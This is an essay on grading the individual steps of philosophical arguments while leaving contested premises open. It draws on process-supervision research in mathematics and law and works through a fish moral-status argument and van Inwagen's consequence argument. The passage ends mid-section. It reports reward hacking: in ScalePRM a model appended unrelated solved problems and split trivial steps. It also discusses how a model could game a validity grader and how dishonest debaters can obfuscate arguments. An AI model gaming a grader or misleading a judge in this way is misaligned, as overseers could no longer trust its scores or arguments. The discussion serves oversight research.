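# Checking the steps of a philosophical argument when its premises are in dispute

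## Grading the steps of an argument without grading its premises

A philosophical argument starts from claims that its author takes as given and moves from them, in one step or in many, to a conclusion. Readers can judge the starting claims and the steps separately. The separation matters for artificial intelligence because one method of training AI systems consists in grading their reasoning step by step, and philosophers rarely agree on where an argument should start. A short argument about fish brings out the difference:

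1. Whatever can suffer has moral status.
2. Fish can suffer.
3. So fish have moral status.

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, whether or not anyone else cares about it. Lines 1 and 2 are premises, meaning claims that an argument uses without deriving them from its other claims. The move from those two lines to line 3 is an inferential step.

Informed people dispute both premises. Suffering, in the ordinary sense, requires consciousness, and *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), a SelfAwarePatterns blog post on a survey of professional philosophers, reports that 65% of them think fish are conscious, compared with 89% for cats. The doubters include careful people. In LSE's *Why is animal consciousness controversial?*, a supporter of the new science of animal consciousness debates his inner critic and counts himself among the reasonable sceptics. The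 other premise, that whatever can suffer has moral status, is doubted for a different reason. When the grant-maker Open Philanthropy investigated which beings deserve moral concern, it used consciousness as one commonly endorsed criterion and acknowledged that it would have to consider other plausible ones. If moral status required, say, the ability to act on reasons, a creature could suffer without having moral status.

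These premises are contested, meaning that informed people dispute them and no accepted method can settle them. More experiments on fish would help with line 2, but a sceptic and an enthusiast can accept all the same observations and still disagree about whether the fish feel anything.

The step to line 3 doesn't have this problem. Someone who is sure that fish feel nothing can agree that, if both premises were true, fish would have moral status. Logicians call such a step or argument valid. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if and only if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. A valid argument can therefore have false premises, as in the article's example: all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices.

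A sound argument is valid and has only true premises, so its conclusion is true. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so a critic who refutes the premise about fish suffering removes one reason to believe that fish have moral status but does not show that they lack it.

In a step check, a grader judges a single inferential step, taking its premises as given. Long arguments contain many steps, and the conclusion of one becomes a premise of the next. If every step is valid, so is the whole argument, because if the initial premises are true, each conclusion that follows must be true as well.

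### The test for a valid step

Validity has an exact test. Susanszky, in *Extending our approach to sets of formulas*, a chapter of a logic textbook, states it for the simplest formal logic. Take the premises, add the denial of the conclusion, and see whether all of these claims could be true together. If they could not, the step is valid. In symbols:

*P*₁, …, *P*ₙ ⊨ *C* if and only if the set {*P*₁, …, *P*ₙ, ¬*C*} is unsatisfiable.

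The sign ⊨ means that the conclusion follows from the premises, and ¬ means "not". A set of claims is unsatisfiable when no possible situation makes them all true.

For the fish argument, let *S* stand for "fish can suffer" and *M* for "fish have moral status". Line 1, applied to fish, is "if *S*, then *M*", and line 2 is *S*. Suppose both lines are true but *M* is false. "If *S*, then *M*" can be true only if *S* is false or *M* is true. But *S* is true by line 2, and *M* is false by supposition. The lines therefore cannot both be true while *M* is false, so the step passes, and checking it required no facts about fish.

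Swapping two of the lines makes the argument invalid. The premises that whatever can suffer has moral status and that fish have moral status don't imply that fish can suffer. Fish might be unable to suffer but have moral status for some other reason, such as being alive. Both premises would then be true and the conclusion false. A grader needs only one such possible situation to fail the step, even if nobody believes it is actual.

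The test is harder to apply to ordinary language than to symbols. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* counts its opening example as valid on the condition that the terms mean the same thing in the premises and in the conclusion. An argument that uses "suffer" could easily break that condition. In line 1 the word presumably means felt distress. A biologist who defends line 2 by pointing out that a hooked fish struggles and releases stress hormones may have shown only that fish suffer in the sense of undergoing harm. If the word has a different meaning in each line, the letter *S* no longer stands for one claim, and the step fails. So someone has to decide what the words mean before checking the logic, and two competent readers may decide differently.

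Some bad arguments also pass the test. An argument whose conclusion repeats a premise passes. So does any argument with contradictory premises, whatever its conclusion, because no possible situation makes all the premises true and the conclusion false. The textbook chapter *Validity and arguments* explains this with premises that make a man named Jack both married and single. A grader can detect contradictory premises without judging which one is false, by running the satisfiability test on the premises alone.

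A more serious restriction is that the test applies only to deductive steps, in which the premises are supposed to guarantee the conclusion. In much reasoning, the premises are meant only to make the conclusion likely. If all swans observed so far have been white and Smoothy is a swan, one may reasonably expect Smoothy to be white, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Smoothy may be a black swan. Arguments about other minds tend to be inductive in this way. The LSE dialogue begins by observing that we credit even the people around us with consciousness by inference to the best explanation. Anyone who wanted to derive "fish can suffer" from fish behaviour, instead of assuming it, would have to use a step that fails the deductive test or add a premise strong enough to make it pass, such as "any animal that behaves in such-and-such a way can suffer". Sceptics would then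 dispute the added premise, which a check of the steps does not assess.

### Outcomes and process

Developers can give an AI system feedback on its reasoning in two ways. With outcome supervision, they check only the final result. In an arithmetic problem, for example, the trainer compares the system's answer with the correct one, and training makes correct answers more likely. With process supervision, each step of the reasoning gets feedback, either from a human or from a process reward model, a second model trained to score steps. A solution that reaches the right number through two errors that cancel out would do well under outcome supervision but badly under process supervision.

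The case for process supervision is strongest where outcomes are hard to obtain. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a position statement from the organisation that built the research assistant Elicit, lists long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research among the tasks where trainers have no results to learn from. People already trust some work of this kind because of how it was done. Before the James Webb Space Telescope had sent back any pictures, engineers expected it to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. Ought also considers it a safety risk to train a system only on measured outcomes, since the system then has an incentive to game the measure, and a capable enough system may find that easier than doing the task.

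The telescope analogy only partly applies to philosophy. The telescope's engineers could vouch for the parts as well as the plan that joined them. Someone checking the fish argument can vouch for how the premises combine but has to leave open whether they are true.

Outcome supervision needs an answer key, and philosophy has none. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers compares two lists of problems. Of the 23 problems that David Hilbert set for mathematicians in 1900, about ten have solutions that everyone accepts and seven more have partial solutions. None of the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy* has led to universal agreement, and hardly any has come close. Chalmers thinks philosophy makes progress, but he argues that philosophers have converged on true answers to the big questions far less than mathematicians and natural scientists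 have.

The majority view among philosophers is a doubtful substitute for the missing key. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports how 1,785 philosophers answered the survey that also produced the figure on fish. A large majority agrees on some questions, with 79.5% accepting or leaning toward the view that an external world exists and that we can know about it. On normative ethics, where respondents could endorse more than one theory, 37% chose virtue ethics, 32% deontology (the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results) and 31% consequentialism. On whether it is permissible to eat animals in ordinary circumstances, 48% said yes and 45% favoured vegetarianism or veganism. Respondents also disagree about logic, with 54% for classical logic and 26% for a non-classical rival, although that dispute rarely affects a step as plain as the one about fish. Bourget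 and Chalmers do not claim that such figures point to the truth, because it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on it. A system that learned to match the majority would learn what a particular group of philosophers, mostly publishing in English, believed in 2020.

### Why anyone wants an AI system that is good at philosophy

Carlsmith argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, a January 2026 essay, that developers can't avoid philosophy by training only on subjects with answers, because AI systems will run into philosophical questions in the course of other work. (He works at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, but writes in a personal capacity.) Philosophers spend much of their time working out how a concept applies to cases that nobody had in mind when people learned to use it. AI systems will have to do the same, often in situations far from anything in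 their training.

His main example is manipulation. Most people can tell brainwashing from honest advice, but they have no developed account of the cases in between, such as emotional rhetoric. A system that could predict in detail how a person would react to each possible phrasing would constantly face such cases. It could not always ask the person for guidance, because it might not have time, the situation might be too complex to explain, or its wording of the question might determine the answer, which is the kind of influence at issue.

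Carlsmith notes that it takes no sophisticated philosophy to recognise that an AI system should not kill people or lie about its motives, and that civilisation has survived plenty of philosophical mistakes. He also expects AI systems to become able to do philosophy as they improve generally, and worries more about whether they will be disposed to use that ability in ways that people would endorse on reflection. But to train or test for that disposition, developers need some way of telling good philosophical reasoning from bad, and he thinks this may be harder in ethics than almost anywhere else. Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened, but a shift in moral opinion doesn't show whether opinion moved in the right direction. Carlsmith also doubts that some questions have a single correct answer, such as whether existing moral practice permits medical experiments on pigs. If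 he is right, some contested premises have no truth value for a grader to find.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, want AI to get better at philosophical reasoning for a related reason. Given the risks of AI development, they favour speeding up particular skills that are likely to do good, including reasoning about what they call conceptual questions. These are questions with no accessible true answer and no widely accepted method of finding one, but on which people can make progress by debating arguments. Their working thesis is that evaluating an argument on such a question is easier and less subjective than evaluating the conclusion.

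Cooper and colleagues illustrate it with an exchange about utilitarianism, the theory that tells us to maximise total well-being. Alice defends the theory, and Bob objects that it fails when the amounts of well-being are infinite. If Alice has said she is discussing a finite world, the objection is nearly irrelevant, and a reader can see this without deciding whether utilitarianism is true. They also point out that philosophy textbooks mostly teach arguments, and that both sides of a debate recognise many of these arguments as important even though the debate remains open.

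### The proposal

Process supervision suggests a way to act on that thesis. A grader would check whether each step of a philosophical argument follows if the premises hold, but would not grade the premises. For the fish argument, the grader would pass the step to line 3 and record no verdict on lines 1 and 2. Two philosophers with opposite views about fish could then give the same grade, and a developer could train on it without taking a side.

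Grading only the steps is narrower than what Cooper and colleagues have in mind. Every step of Bob's objection about infinite amounts could be valid and the objection could still be irrelevant, which a step check would not record. The narrower check is attractive because validity, unlike relevance, has an exact definition.

The proposal depends first on whether people or machines can grade the steps reliably. The definition of validity is exact, but philosophers write in prose, leave premises out and let the meanings of words drift, so a grader has to interpret an argument before testing it. A grader who has an opinion about fish may also find it hard to set that opinion aside. Evidence comes from mathematics and law, where researchers have built step graders, and from attempts by philosophers, students and computer programs to lay out philosophical arguments line by line.

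Even a perfect grade for an argument's steps may reflect little of the argument's quality. Chalmers sets out his case about philosophical progress as a numbered argument. Its premises are that philosophers have not converged to any large degree on the big questions, and that if they have not converged, they have not converged on the truth. He covers validity in one four-word sentence and spends the rest of his defence on the premises, remarking that the argument depends mainly on the first. The argument would have earned full marks on a check of its steps even if no one had surveyed philosophers about their views.

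## Mathematics and law: checking each step against its stated premises

Most step graders are models trained on steps that have already been graded. Developers of graders for mathematics have paid people to grade these steps, computed the grades from known answers, and taken votes among other models. Computing grades from known answers won't work for philosophy, which has none.

### Labels from people and labels from answers

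In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues had people label solutions that a model built on GPT-4 wrote to competition mathematics problems. One problem was to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. The model called the numerator *x*, set *x*/(3*x* − 7) equal to 2/5, rearranged this to 5*x* = 6*x* − 14 and got *x* = 14. Labellers marked a line positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if it was ambiguous, for instance because it was technically valid but a poor suggestion.

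The grader learned from these labels only up to the first mistake in a solution. If the solution had contained the mistake 5*x* = 6*x* − 7, the grader would have learned that this line was wrong but nothing about the next line, *x* = 7, which follows correctly from it.

The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To test the grader, Lightman and colleagues generated up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems kept out of training. For each solution, the grader estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these probabilities. It then chose the solution with the highest product for each problem. The chosen solution had the right final answer for 78.2% of the problems.

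A grader trained only on final answers was worse at choosing solutions, but it had learned from a different and much larger set, so the comparison was uneven. The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment in which every grader learned from the same solutions and the large step grader supplied the labels in place of humans. The graders trained on step labels still did better. The large step grader also outperformed the final-answer grader on recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, by 72.9% to 63.8%.

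The labels do not separate validity from truth, since "correct and reasonable" covers both. This does little harm in mathematics because the problem stipulates where the solution starts. A labeller can take it as given, for example, that the denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. Someone who applied the same instructions to "fish can suffer" would have to take a side in the dispute about fish before labelling it.

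Human labels are also expensive. *MM-PRM* (2025), a paper on step grading for mathematical problems with images, describes hand labelling as high in quality but slow and difficult to scale. One way round the cost comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and measured that potential by having a model finish the solution several times from that step onward. If *N* continuations end in the answers *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ, and the known answer is *a*\*, the score is

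score = (number of continuations whose answer is *a*\*) / *N*.

Wang and colleagues used eight continuations per step. With that many, the line 5*x* = 6*x* − 14 would score close to 1, since almost any competent continuation ends in 14, and the slip 5*x* = 6*x* − 7 would score close to 0. For training, they used a cruder version that labels a step good if even one continuation reaches the known answer. A wrong step can then be labeled good because one continuation happened to repair it, and they acknowledge some noise from this. Training with the step grader still raised the share of competition problems a small model solved from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% after training with a grader of final answers.

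The formula is undefined without a known answer, *a*\*. Suppose a developer applied it to the fish argument and used "fish have moral status" as the known answer. If six of eight continuations from the line "fish can suffer" ended in that conclusion and the other two in its denial, the line would score 0.75. A developer who thought that fish lack moral status would score the same line 0.25, even though the logic is the same. The method would train a grader to prefer steps that lead to the conclusion the developer already held, including invalid steps.

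*AutoPSV* (2024) can label the steps in new mathematics problems without being given their answers, but its verifier model must first be trained on solutions whose final answers are known to be right or wrong. After each step, the verifier estimates how likely the solution is to end correctly, and a sharp change in that estimate points to an error. In philosophy, there would be no solutions with known answers to train the verifier on.

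### Majority votes without an answer key

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, labelled solution steps without using known answers. They took 8,000 mathematics problems, had one model write eight solutions to each, and had a larger model check every solution 16 times. They labelled each step with the majority verdict. They then trained a step grader on about 63,000 examples and tested it on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which human experts had located the earliest mistake, if there was one. The test's F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on flawless ones, so a grader can't score well by approving or rejecting everything.

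The grader trained on majority verdicts scored 67.5. A grader trained on single verdicts scored 63.9, and one trained on labels from a checker that could see the right answer scored 66.4. Knowing the answer seems to have made the labels slightly worse. Rahman and colleagues explain that a checker who knows the answer tends to pass flawed steps when a solution's final answer is right and to fail good steps when it is wrong. This is encouraging for philosophy because it suggests that a grader can judge a step without being told whether the conclusion is true, and may even do better that way.

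However, voting cannot correct a mistake that the checker keeps making on the same step. The researchers labelled 788 steps by hand without looking at the machine labels. Single verdicts agreed with theirs on 76% of the steps, and majority verdicts on 89%. If each of the 16 verdicts had an independent 76% chance of being right on every step, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. Mistakes in the hand labels may explain some of the gap, but most of it probably comes from the checker repeating its own mistakes.

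*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, lists correlated errors among the risks that grow as feedback depends less on independent evidence. In mathematics, a researcher can find shared errors by comparing the votes with the known answers. A model that reads "suffer" carelessly, or lets its view of fish influence its judgment of the logic, would do so in most of its 16 verdicts, and there would be no answer key to expose the error. Rahman and colleagues tested their method only on mathematics, although they suggest extending it to open-ended subjects.

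### Checking a step against only what it rests on

All of these graders read the whole solution up to the step in question. A strict step check should look only at the step and the claims it follows from. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) built a procedure that does this in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*. For each step, a language model first picks out the earlier steps that step depends on. They call these the step's premises, but most are conclusions of earlier steps, so "supports" is a less confusing name.

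The supports of a step *s*ᵢ are a set *P*ᵢ of earlier steps that meets two conditions. *F*(*s* | *P*) is 1 if a checker can verify *s* from *P*, and 0 if it can't.

- Verifiability: *F*(*s*ᵢ | *P*ᵢ) = 1. The set is enough to check the step.
- Minimality: *F*(*s*ᵢ | *P*ᵢ without *s*ⱼ) = 0 for every *s*ⱼ in *P*ᵢ. Nothing in the set is superfluous.

In the fraction problem, the line 5*x* = 6*x* − 14 depends only on the equation just before it. A checker needs that equation to verify the line, but doesn't need the wording of the problem or the definition of *x*. Drawing an arrow from each supporting statement to the step that uses it turns the solution into a graph.

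The procedure has three stages. The first finds the supports of every step. In the second, a language model checks each step alone for miscalculations, and together with its supports for logical inconsistencies. Mukherjee and colleagues call both kinds native errors. In the third, a simple search through the graph finds accumulation errors, which are steps that passed the second stage but rest on a step that failed it. For example, if 5*x* = 6*x* − 7 is a native error, *x* = 7 is an accumulation error, because it follows validly from that equation and is wrong only because the equation is.

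Lightman and colleagues had avoided this case by ignoring everything after the first mistake. It is the interesting case for philosophy, because a critic who rejects the premise about fish suffering wants to know which later steps depend on that premise and which have other support.

To test the procedure, Mukherjee and colleagues assembled 607 solutions to school and competition problems. The set included correct and incorrect solutions written by a small model, and others in which GPT-4o had planted errors. Accumulation errors made up 741 of about 3,600 steps, nearly as many as all the native errors combined. OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference labels. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples by hand and disagreed with its labels about supports in four samples and about errors in five.

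Larger models were good at finding the supports. Llama 3.1 70B recovered 96% to 98% of them, depending on the source of the problems, and GPT-4o recovered 90% to 94%. The much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B recovered only 60% to 73%. Mukherjee and colleagues also tried asking models about each earlier step separately, but this took more computation and led them to label too many steps as supports.

They report that checking steps against their supports improved error identification by 6 to 16 percentage points. The results for four of the models, on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH), vary more than that range suggests. The figures are percentages of steps classified correctly.

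| Model | GSM8K, whole solution | GSM8K, supports only | MATH, whole solution | MATH, supports only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 65 | 60 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71 | 82 | 70 | 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 63 | 81 | 68 | 77 |
| GPT-4o | 69 | 80 | 67 | 76 |

The smallest model got worse on competition problems. Every model also became more likely to mark correct steps as wrong. On flawless competition solutions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99% to 92%. The largest improvement was on accumulation errors, which are steps that follow correctly from an earlier mistake. In wrong solutions to grade-school problems, GPT-4o recognised 13% of these errors when it read the whole solution and 45% with the graph. A model tends to approve *x* = 7 after 5*x* = 6*x* − 7 because the algebra is correct. The graph search can still catch the error because it only follows the arrows back to the earlier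 mistake.

Planted errors were easier to find than natural ones. On grade-school math problems, GPT-4o classified 87% of steps correctly in solutions with planted errors and 65% in solutions with naturally occurring errors. A philosopher who tested a step grader on textbook fallacies would probably overrate it for the same reason.

### Marking premises as contested

Mukherjee and colleagues need only two verdicts, correct and incorrect, because a mathematical claim is one or the other and the checker can usually find out which. The adaptation to philosophy that follows is not theirs, and no experiment supports it yet. It adds a third status, "contested", for premises that the grader declines to judge. A longer version of the fish argument shows how this would work:

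1. Whatever can suffer has moral status. (contested)
2. Fish can suffer. (contested)
3. So fish have moral status. (from 1 and 2)
4. Anglers who catch and release fish injure them for sport. (accepted)
5. It is wrong to injure a being with moral status for sport. (contested)
6. So catch-and-release angling is wrong. (from 3, 4 and 5)

A grader would check the two inferential steps as before. Both pass. The search through the graph would then collect disputes in the way that Mukherjee and colleagues' search collects errors. Let *D*(*s*) be the set of contested premises on which a claim *s* depends. For a contested premise, *D* contains just that premise. For an accepted premise it is empty. For a derived claim it combines the sets of all its supports:

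*D*(*s*ᵢ) = the union of *D*(*s*ⱼ) over all *s*ⱼ in *P*ᵢ.

This gives *D*(3) = {1, 2} and *D*(6) = {1, 2, 5}. The output is that angling of this kind is wrong if claims 1, 2 and 5 are true, which an angler and a vegan could both accept because it is not a verdict on angling. The angler could also see that rejecting claim 5 leaves the support for line 3 intact, while rejecting claim 2 removes the support for both lines 3 and 6.

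A step that rests on an error should itself be marked as an error, but a step that rests on a contested premise should keep its full grade and have that premise added to its list. If the step to line 6 were invalid, however, its list would be useless, because the conclusion would not follow even for someone who accepted every premise on it.

Naming only the supports a step needs matters more in philosophy than in mathematics. Mukherjee and colleagues care mainly about missing supports, since an extra one doesn't stop a checker from verifying the step. In a philosophical argument, an extra support adds a dispute that doesn't affect the conclusion, and opponents may waste time on it. Models often name extra supports. About three in ten of the supports that GPT-4o named in competition problems were absent from the reference labels.

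The rule also assumes that each claim has one set of supports. Someone might argue that fish have moral status because they can suffer and, separately, because they are alive. Line 3 holds if either argument works, so combining their premises into a single list would make the conclusion seem to depend on more than it does. The graph would have to list the two sets separately, as alternatives.

Another difficulty is that *P*ᵢ can contain only claims the author has stated, whereas a mathematical checker supplies unstated rules of algebra. If claim 5 were missing from the angling argument, line 6 would fail the check, and someone would have to decide whether to call the step invalid or add the missing claim and mark it contested.

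### Legal reasoning

In law, as in mathematics, a reasoner usually starts from claims that someone else has fixed, which in law are the rules and the facts of the case. The reasoner must then apply words to situations, as in philosophy. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025) used 175 multiple-choice questions from a student guide to American civil procedure. Each question came with the relevant legal background, so the models did not have to recall the law, and each had an expert's answer with an explanation.

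They graded solutions by hand and used them to draw up a list of errors at two levels. At the premise level, a line may misinterpret the rule or the facts, be irrelevant, or state something that the case materials contradict or don't contain. At the conclusion level, an answer, whether right or wrong, may come from false or incomplete premises, or a solution may choose the right option but misstate that option's content.

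Mishra and colleagues call every line before the final answer a premise, so their premise-level errors include bad inferences, such as misapplying a rule, as well as false starting claims. A philosophical grader needs to separate premises from steps more clearly than this. They also treat a wrong conclusion from correct premises as a special case of incomplete premises, reasoning that some needed premise must have been missing. Any invalid step can be redescribed this way. That is harmless when an expert answer shows which premise the law would supply, but a philosopher may have several candidates for the missing premise, each of them contested.

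GPT-4o then graded the solutions of five models from 2023 and 2024, about 4,800 lines in all. The table gives the average share of error-free lines, the share of right answers, and the share of right answers that the model reached without any error. The study calls the first measure soundness, although logicians use the word differently.

| Model | Error-free lines | Right answers | Right answers with error-free reasoning |
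|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 37% | 13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 49% | 45% | 14% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61% | 42% | 22% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 73% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 74% | 45% |

By these figures, about 40% of GPT-4o's right answers came with flawed reasoning. Outcome supervision would have rewarded these answers. Mishra and colleagues infer that the models often rely on superficial patterns instead of reasoning from the rules.

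Their own data suggest that the problem is smaller than the table implies. The automatic grader recognised between 84% and 91% of the faulty lines that people had found, and between 86% and 94% of the good ones. It recognised 87% of the good lines in GPT-4 Turbo's solutions. If its mistakes on good lines are random, it would wrongly mark at least one line as faulty in about half of all flawless five-line solutions. On the 30 questions that people graded by hand, GPT-4 Turbo got 60% right, and 50% right with error-free reasoning. That gap is 10 points, compared with 31 in the automatic results, though 30 questions is a small sample. When the researchers used Gemini 1.5 Flash as the grader instead of GPT-4o, with the same instructions, it recognised only 21% of the good lines in one model's solutions.

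One of the questions shows why legal prose is harder to grade than algebra. Marla has moved to Denver for a two-year course. She isn't sure she will like it, but she has thought of looking for work in Denver whether or not she finishes. Her legal domicile is the place where she lives and intends to remain indefinitely, and the right answer is Colorado because she has no definite plan to leave. One model chose Colorado after remarking that her intent was "somewhat ambiguous". The automatic grader marked this remark as a misinterpretation because the law treats open-ended plans as an intention to stay. Yet Mishra and colleagues also call Marla's plans ambiguous when they explain the case elsewhere in the paper. Whether the remark is an error depends on whether "ambiguous" describes her state of mind or its legal significance.

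The human graders were students working from an 11-point guide, and they agreed closely with one another in a test on ten solutions (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They could also consult the expert answers, which they needed to detect misinterpretations. A philosopher grading the fish argument has no expert answer to check it against.

### DeepSeek's reasons for giving up step grading

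The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried process reward models, which grade each step of a solution, while building its reasoning model R1, but *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) lists them among its unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek had trouble defining a single step in general reasoning and deciding whether an intermediate step was correct, since automatic labels were unsatisfactory and human labels would not scale. It also expected a model in training to learn to exploit any step grader that was itself a model. Preventing this would require retraining the grader, which would complicate the whole process. DeepSeek acknowledged that such graders are good at ranking finished solutions, but judged the benefit in large-scale training too small for the extra computation.

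Steps are easier to define in an argument than in free-flowing thought, because an author can number the lines. *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) graded steps in logic puzzles on whether they were valid, whether later steps used their conclusions, and whether they were atomic, meaning that they applied exactly one rule of inference. GPT-4.1 mini judged validity and atomicity with over 98% accuracy on 200 steps that people had checked. This is much better than any of the legal results, but the puzzles' sentences were designed to have one logical form. The result therefore supports the view that models can judge validity once the interpretation is settled, but it provides little evidence about whether they can settle the interpretation.

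ScalePRM partly addresses the problem of judging whether steps are correct, since its automatic labels were good enough to train with. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests after training on the grader's verdicts, compared with 43.9% after training on known answers. The experiment was far smaller than DeepSeek's.

The same experiment bears out DeepSeek's worry about exploitation. When no rule prevented it, the model learned to append an unrelated problem that it had already solved, and the grader gave full marks to that instead. When part of the reward depended on the fraction of correct steps, the model split simple operations into many trivial ones. Under another scheme, it put the whole solution into a single step. Rahman and colleagues blocked these tricks with format rules and penalties. They got their 47.4% with a scheme that rewarded the grader's overall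 verdict rather than the number of good steps.

A model trained on the validity of philosophical steps could use even easier tricks. It could restate its premises in slightly different words, since a step that repeats a premise is always valid. It could also move every doubtful claim into a premise, which a step check doesn't cover. A list of contested premises would expose the second trick, but only if the grader recognises a new premise as contested.

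DeepSeek could give up step grading because it could instead reward right answers in mathematics and programming, which is not an option in philosophy. DeepSeek's objection to step grading also has less force when a step grader only ranks or comments on finished arguments, because no model is being trained to raise the grader's scores.

### Obfuscated arguments

Beth Barnes described a different problem in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020). It grew out of work on debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. A dishonest debater can build an argument with so many plausible parts that an honest opponent can't say which part is wrong, even though the opponent is confident that the conclusion is.

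A quick test can establish that a number of several hundred digits is not prime without finding any of its factors. Someone who wants to claim that it is prime can divide the possible factors into a million ranges and assert that each range contains none. The inference is valid, because the number would be prime if all the assertions were true. At least one assertion must be false, but for a suitably chosen number neither side has a practical way to find out which. A judge who considers the assertions one at a time will find each overwhelmingly likely to be true.

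An argument's score depends partly on how a grader combines its verdicts on the steps. Wang and colleagues gave a solution the score of its weakest step, so an argument with 100 steps, each 99% likely to be correct, scores 0.99. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities, which gives the same argument about 0.37. The lower score reflects the chance that at least one step is wrong, even though each is probably right. Multiplying lowers the scores of long honest arguments just as much, unless something like a logic solver can certify each step and bring its probability to 1. A judge could also put the burden on the arguer and refuse to accept an argument too large for anyone to search for the flaw.

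Most philosophical arguments are short enough to search for a flaw, but the flaw may still be impossible to locate. In the ancient paradox of the heap, 10,000 grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. Applying the second claim 9,999 times leads to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap. Every step is valid. If the second claim is written out as 9,999 separate premises, one for each grain removed, hardly anyone would mark any particular one as contested, yet they cannot all be true.

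## Two philosophical proofs checked line by line

The steps of the heap argument use rules that hardly anyone doubts. Other philosophical arguments need a new rule that the author has to invent and defend. Checking the steps can then reveal a mistake, as it did in one of the most influential modern arguments about free will.

### The consequence argument

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. Compatibilists think people in a deterministic world could still make free choices, and incompatibilists disagree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism*, many philosophers regard Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument as the best case for incompatibilism. Van Inwagen argues that if determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and events in the remote past. It isn't up to us what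 happened before we were born or what the laws are, so he concludes that, if determinism is true, our acts aren't up to us either.

Van Inwagen thought of the argument as a graduate student in 1965 and published it ten years later. In *Thinking about Free Will* (2017), he recalls that journals kept rejecting it because "the conclusion of the argument was known to be false". The referees were judging the argument by whether its conclusion agreed with the majority view of the time.

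To turn the argument into a proof, van Inwagen had to connect two vocabularies. Determinism is a thesis about propositions and states of the world, while free will is a thesis about agents and what they are able to do. As van Inwagen explains in *Ginet's Principle*, there is little hope of formally deducing one thesis from another if they have only logical words in common. In the version of the argument that has drawn the most criticism, from his 1983 book *An Essay on Free Will*, an operator called N makes the connection:

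N*p* means "*p*, and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether *p*".

The sign □*p* means that *p* is logically necessary. *p* → *q* means "if *p*, then *q*" in the logician's thin sense, in which it is false only when *p* is true and *q* is false. Van Inwagen proposed two rules for N:

- Alpha: from □*p*, infer N*p*.
- Beta: from N*p* and N(*p* → *q*), infer N*q*.

Alpha is the rule that no one has a choice about logical truths. Van Inwagen illustrated Beta with an exploding sun. If no one has a choice about whether the sun explodes, and no one has a choice about whether all life ends if it does, then no one has a choice about whether all life ends.

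Let *H* describe the complete state of the world at some time before there were any people, and let *L* state all the laws of nature. *P* can be any truth at all, such as "Ann did not raise her hand at the meeting". The proof assumes determinism and derives that no one ever had a choice about *P*:

1. □((*H* & *L*) → *P*) (determinism)
2. □(*H* → (*L* → *P*)) (from 1)
3. N(*H* → (*L* → *P*)) (from 2 by Alpha)
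4. N*H* (premise: no one has a choice about the remote past)
5. N(*L* → *P*) (from 3 and 4 by Beta)
6. N*L* (premise: no one has a choice about the laws)
7. N*P* (from 5 and 6 by Beta)

Most of these lines are easy to grade. Line 2 only rearranges line 1, and Alpha has few critics. The two lines that rely on Beta are harder.

Beta looks a little like a well-known fallacy. Necessarily, if it is true that it will rain tomorrow, then it will rain tomorrow. But even if it is true, it doesn't follow that rain tomorrow is necessary. That would follow only if the second premise, that it is true that it will rain tomorrow, were also necessary. Beta copies the valid form, in which both premises are necessary, but replaces "necessarily" with "no one has a choice". Van Inwagen thought the two notions were similar enough for the rule to hold, but Hausmann (2025), in *How to Make Beta Better*, quotes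 him as saying in 1983 that he knew of no accepted rules from which he could deduce Beta, and that the prospect of showing it to be valid appeared bleak.

Early critics attacked rule Beta with a compatibilist account of ability. If "Ann is able to raise her hand" only means that she would raise it if she tried, then both premises of the proof are true, because she would fail if she tried to change the past or the laws. But the conclusion is false, since determinism allows that her hand would have gone up if she had tried to raise it. Incompatibilists were not persuaded, because they found Beta more plausible than any such account, and even compatibilists had rejected the simplest ones. To grade the step, someone would have had to take a side on what ability is, which was close to the question the proof was supposed to answer.

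### The untossed coin

In 1996, Thomas McKay and David Johnson found an objection that doesn't depend on a compatibilist account of ability. They first showed that anyone who accepts Alpha and Beta must also accept a rule called agglomeration, which allows one to infer N(*p* & *q*) from N*p* and N*q*. Hausmann gives the derivation:

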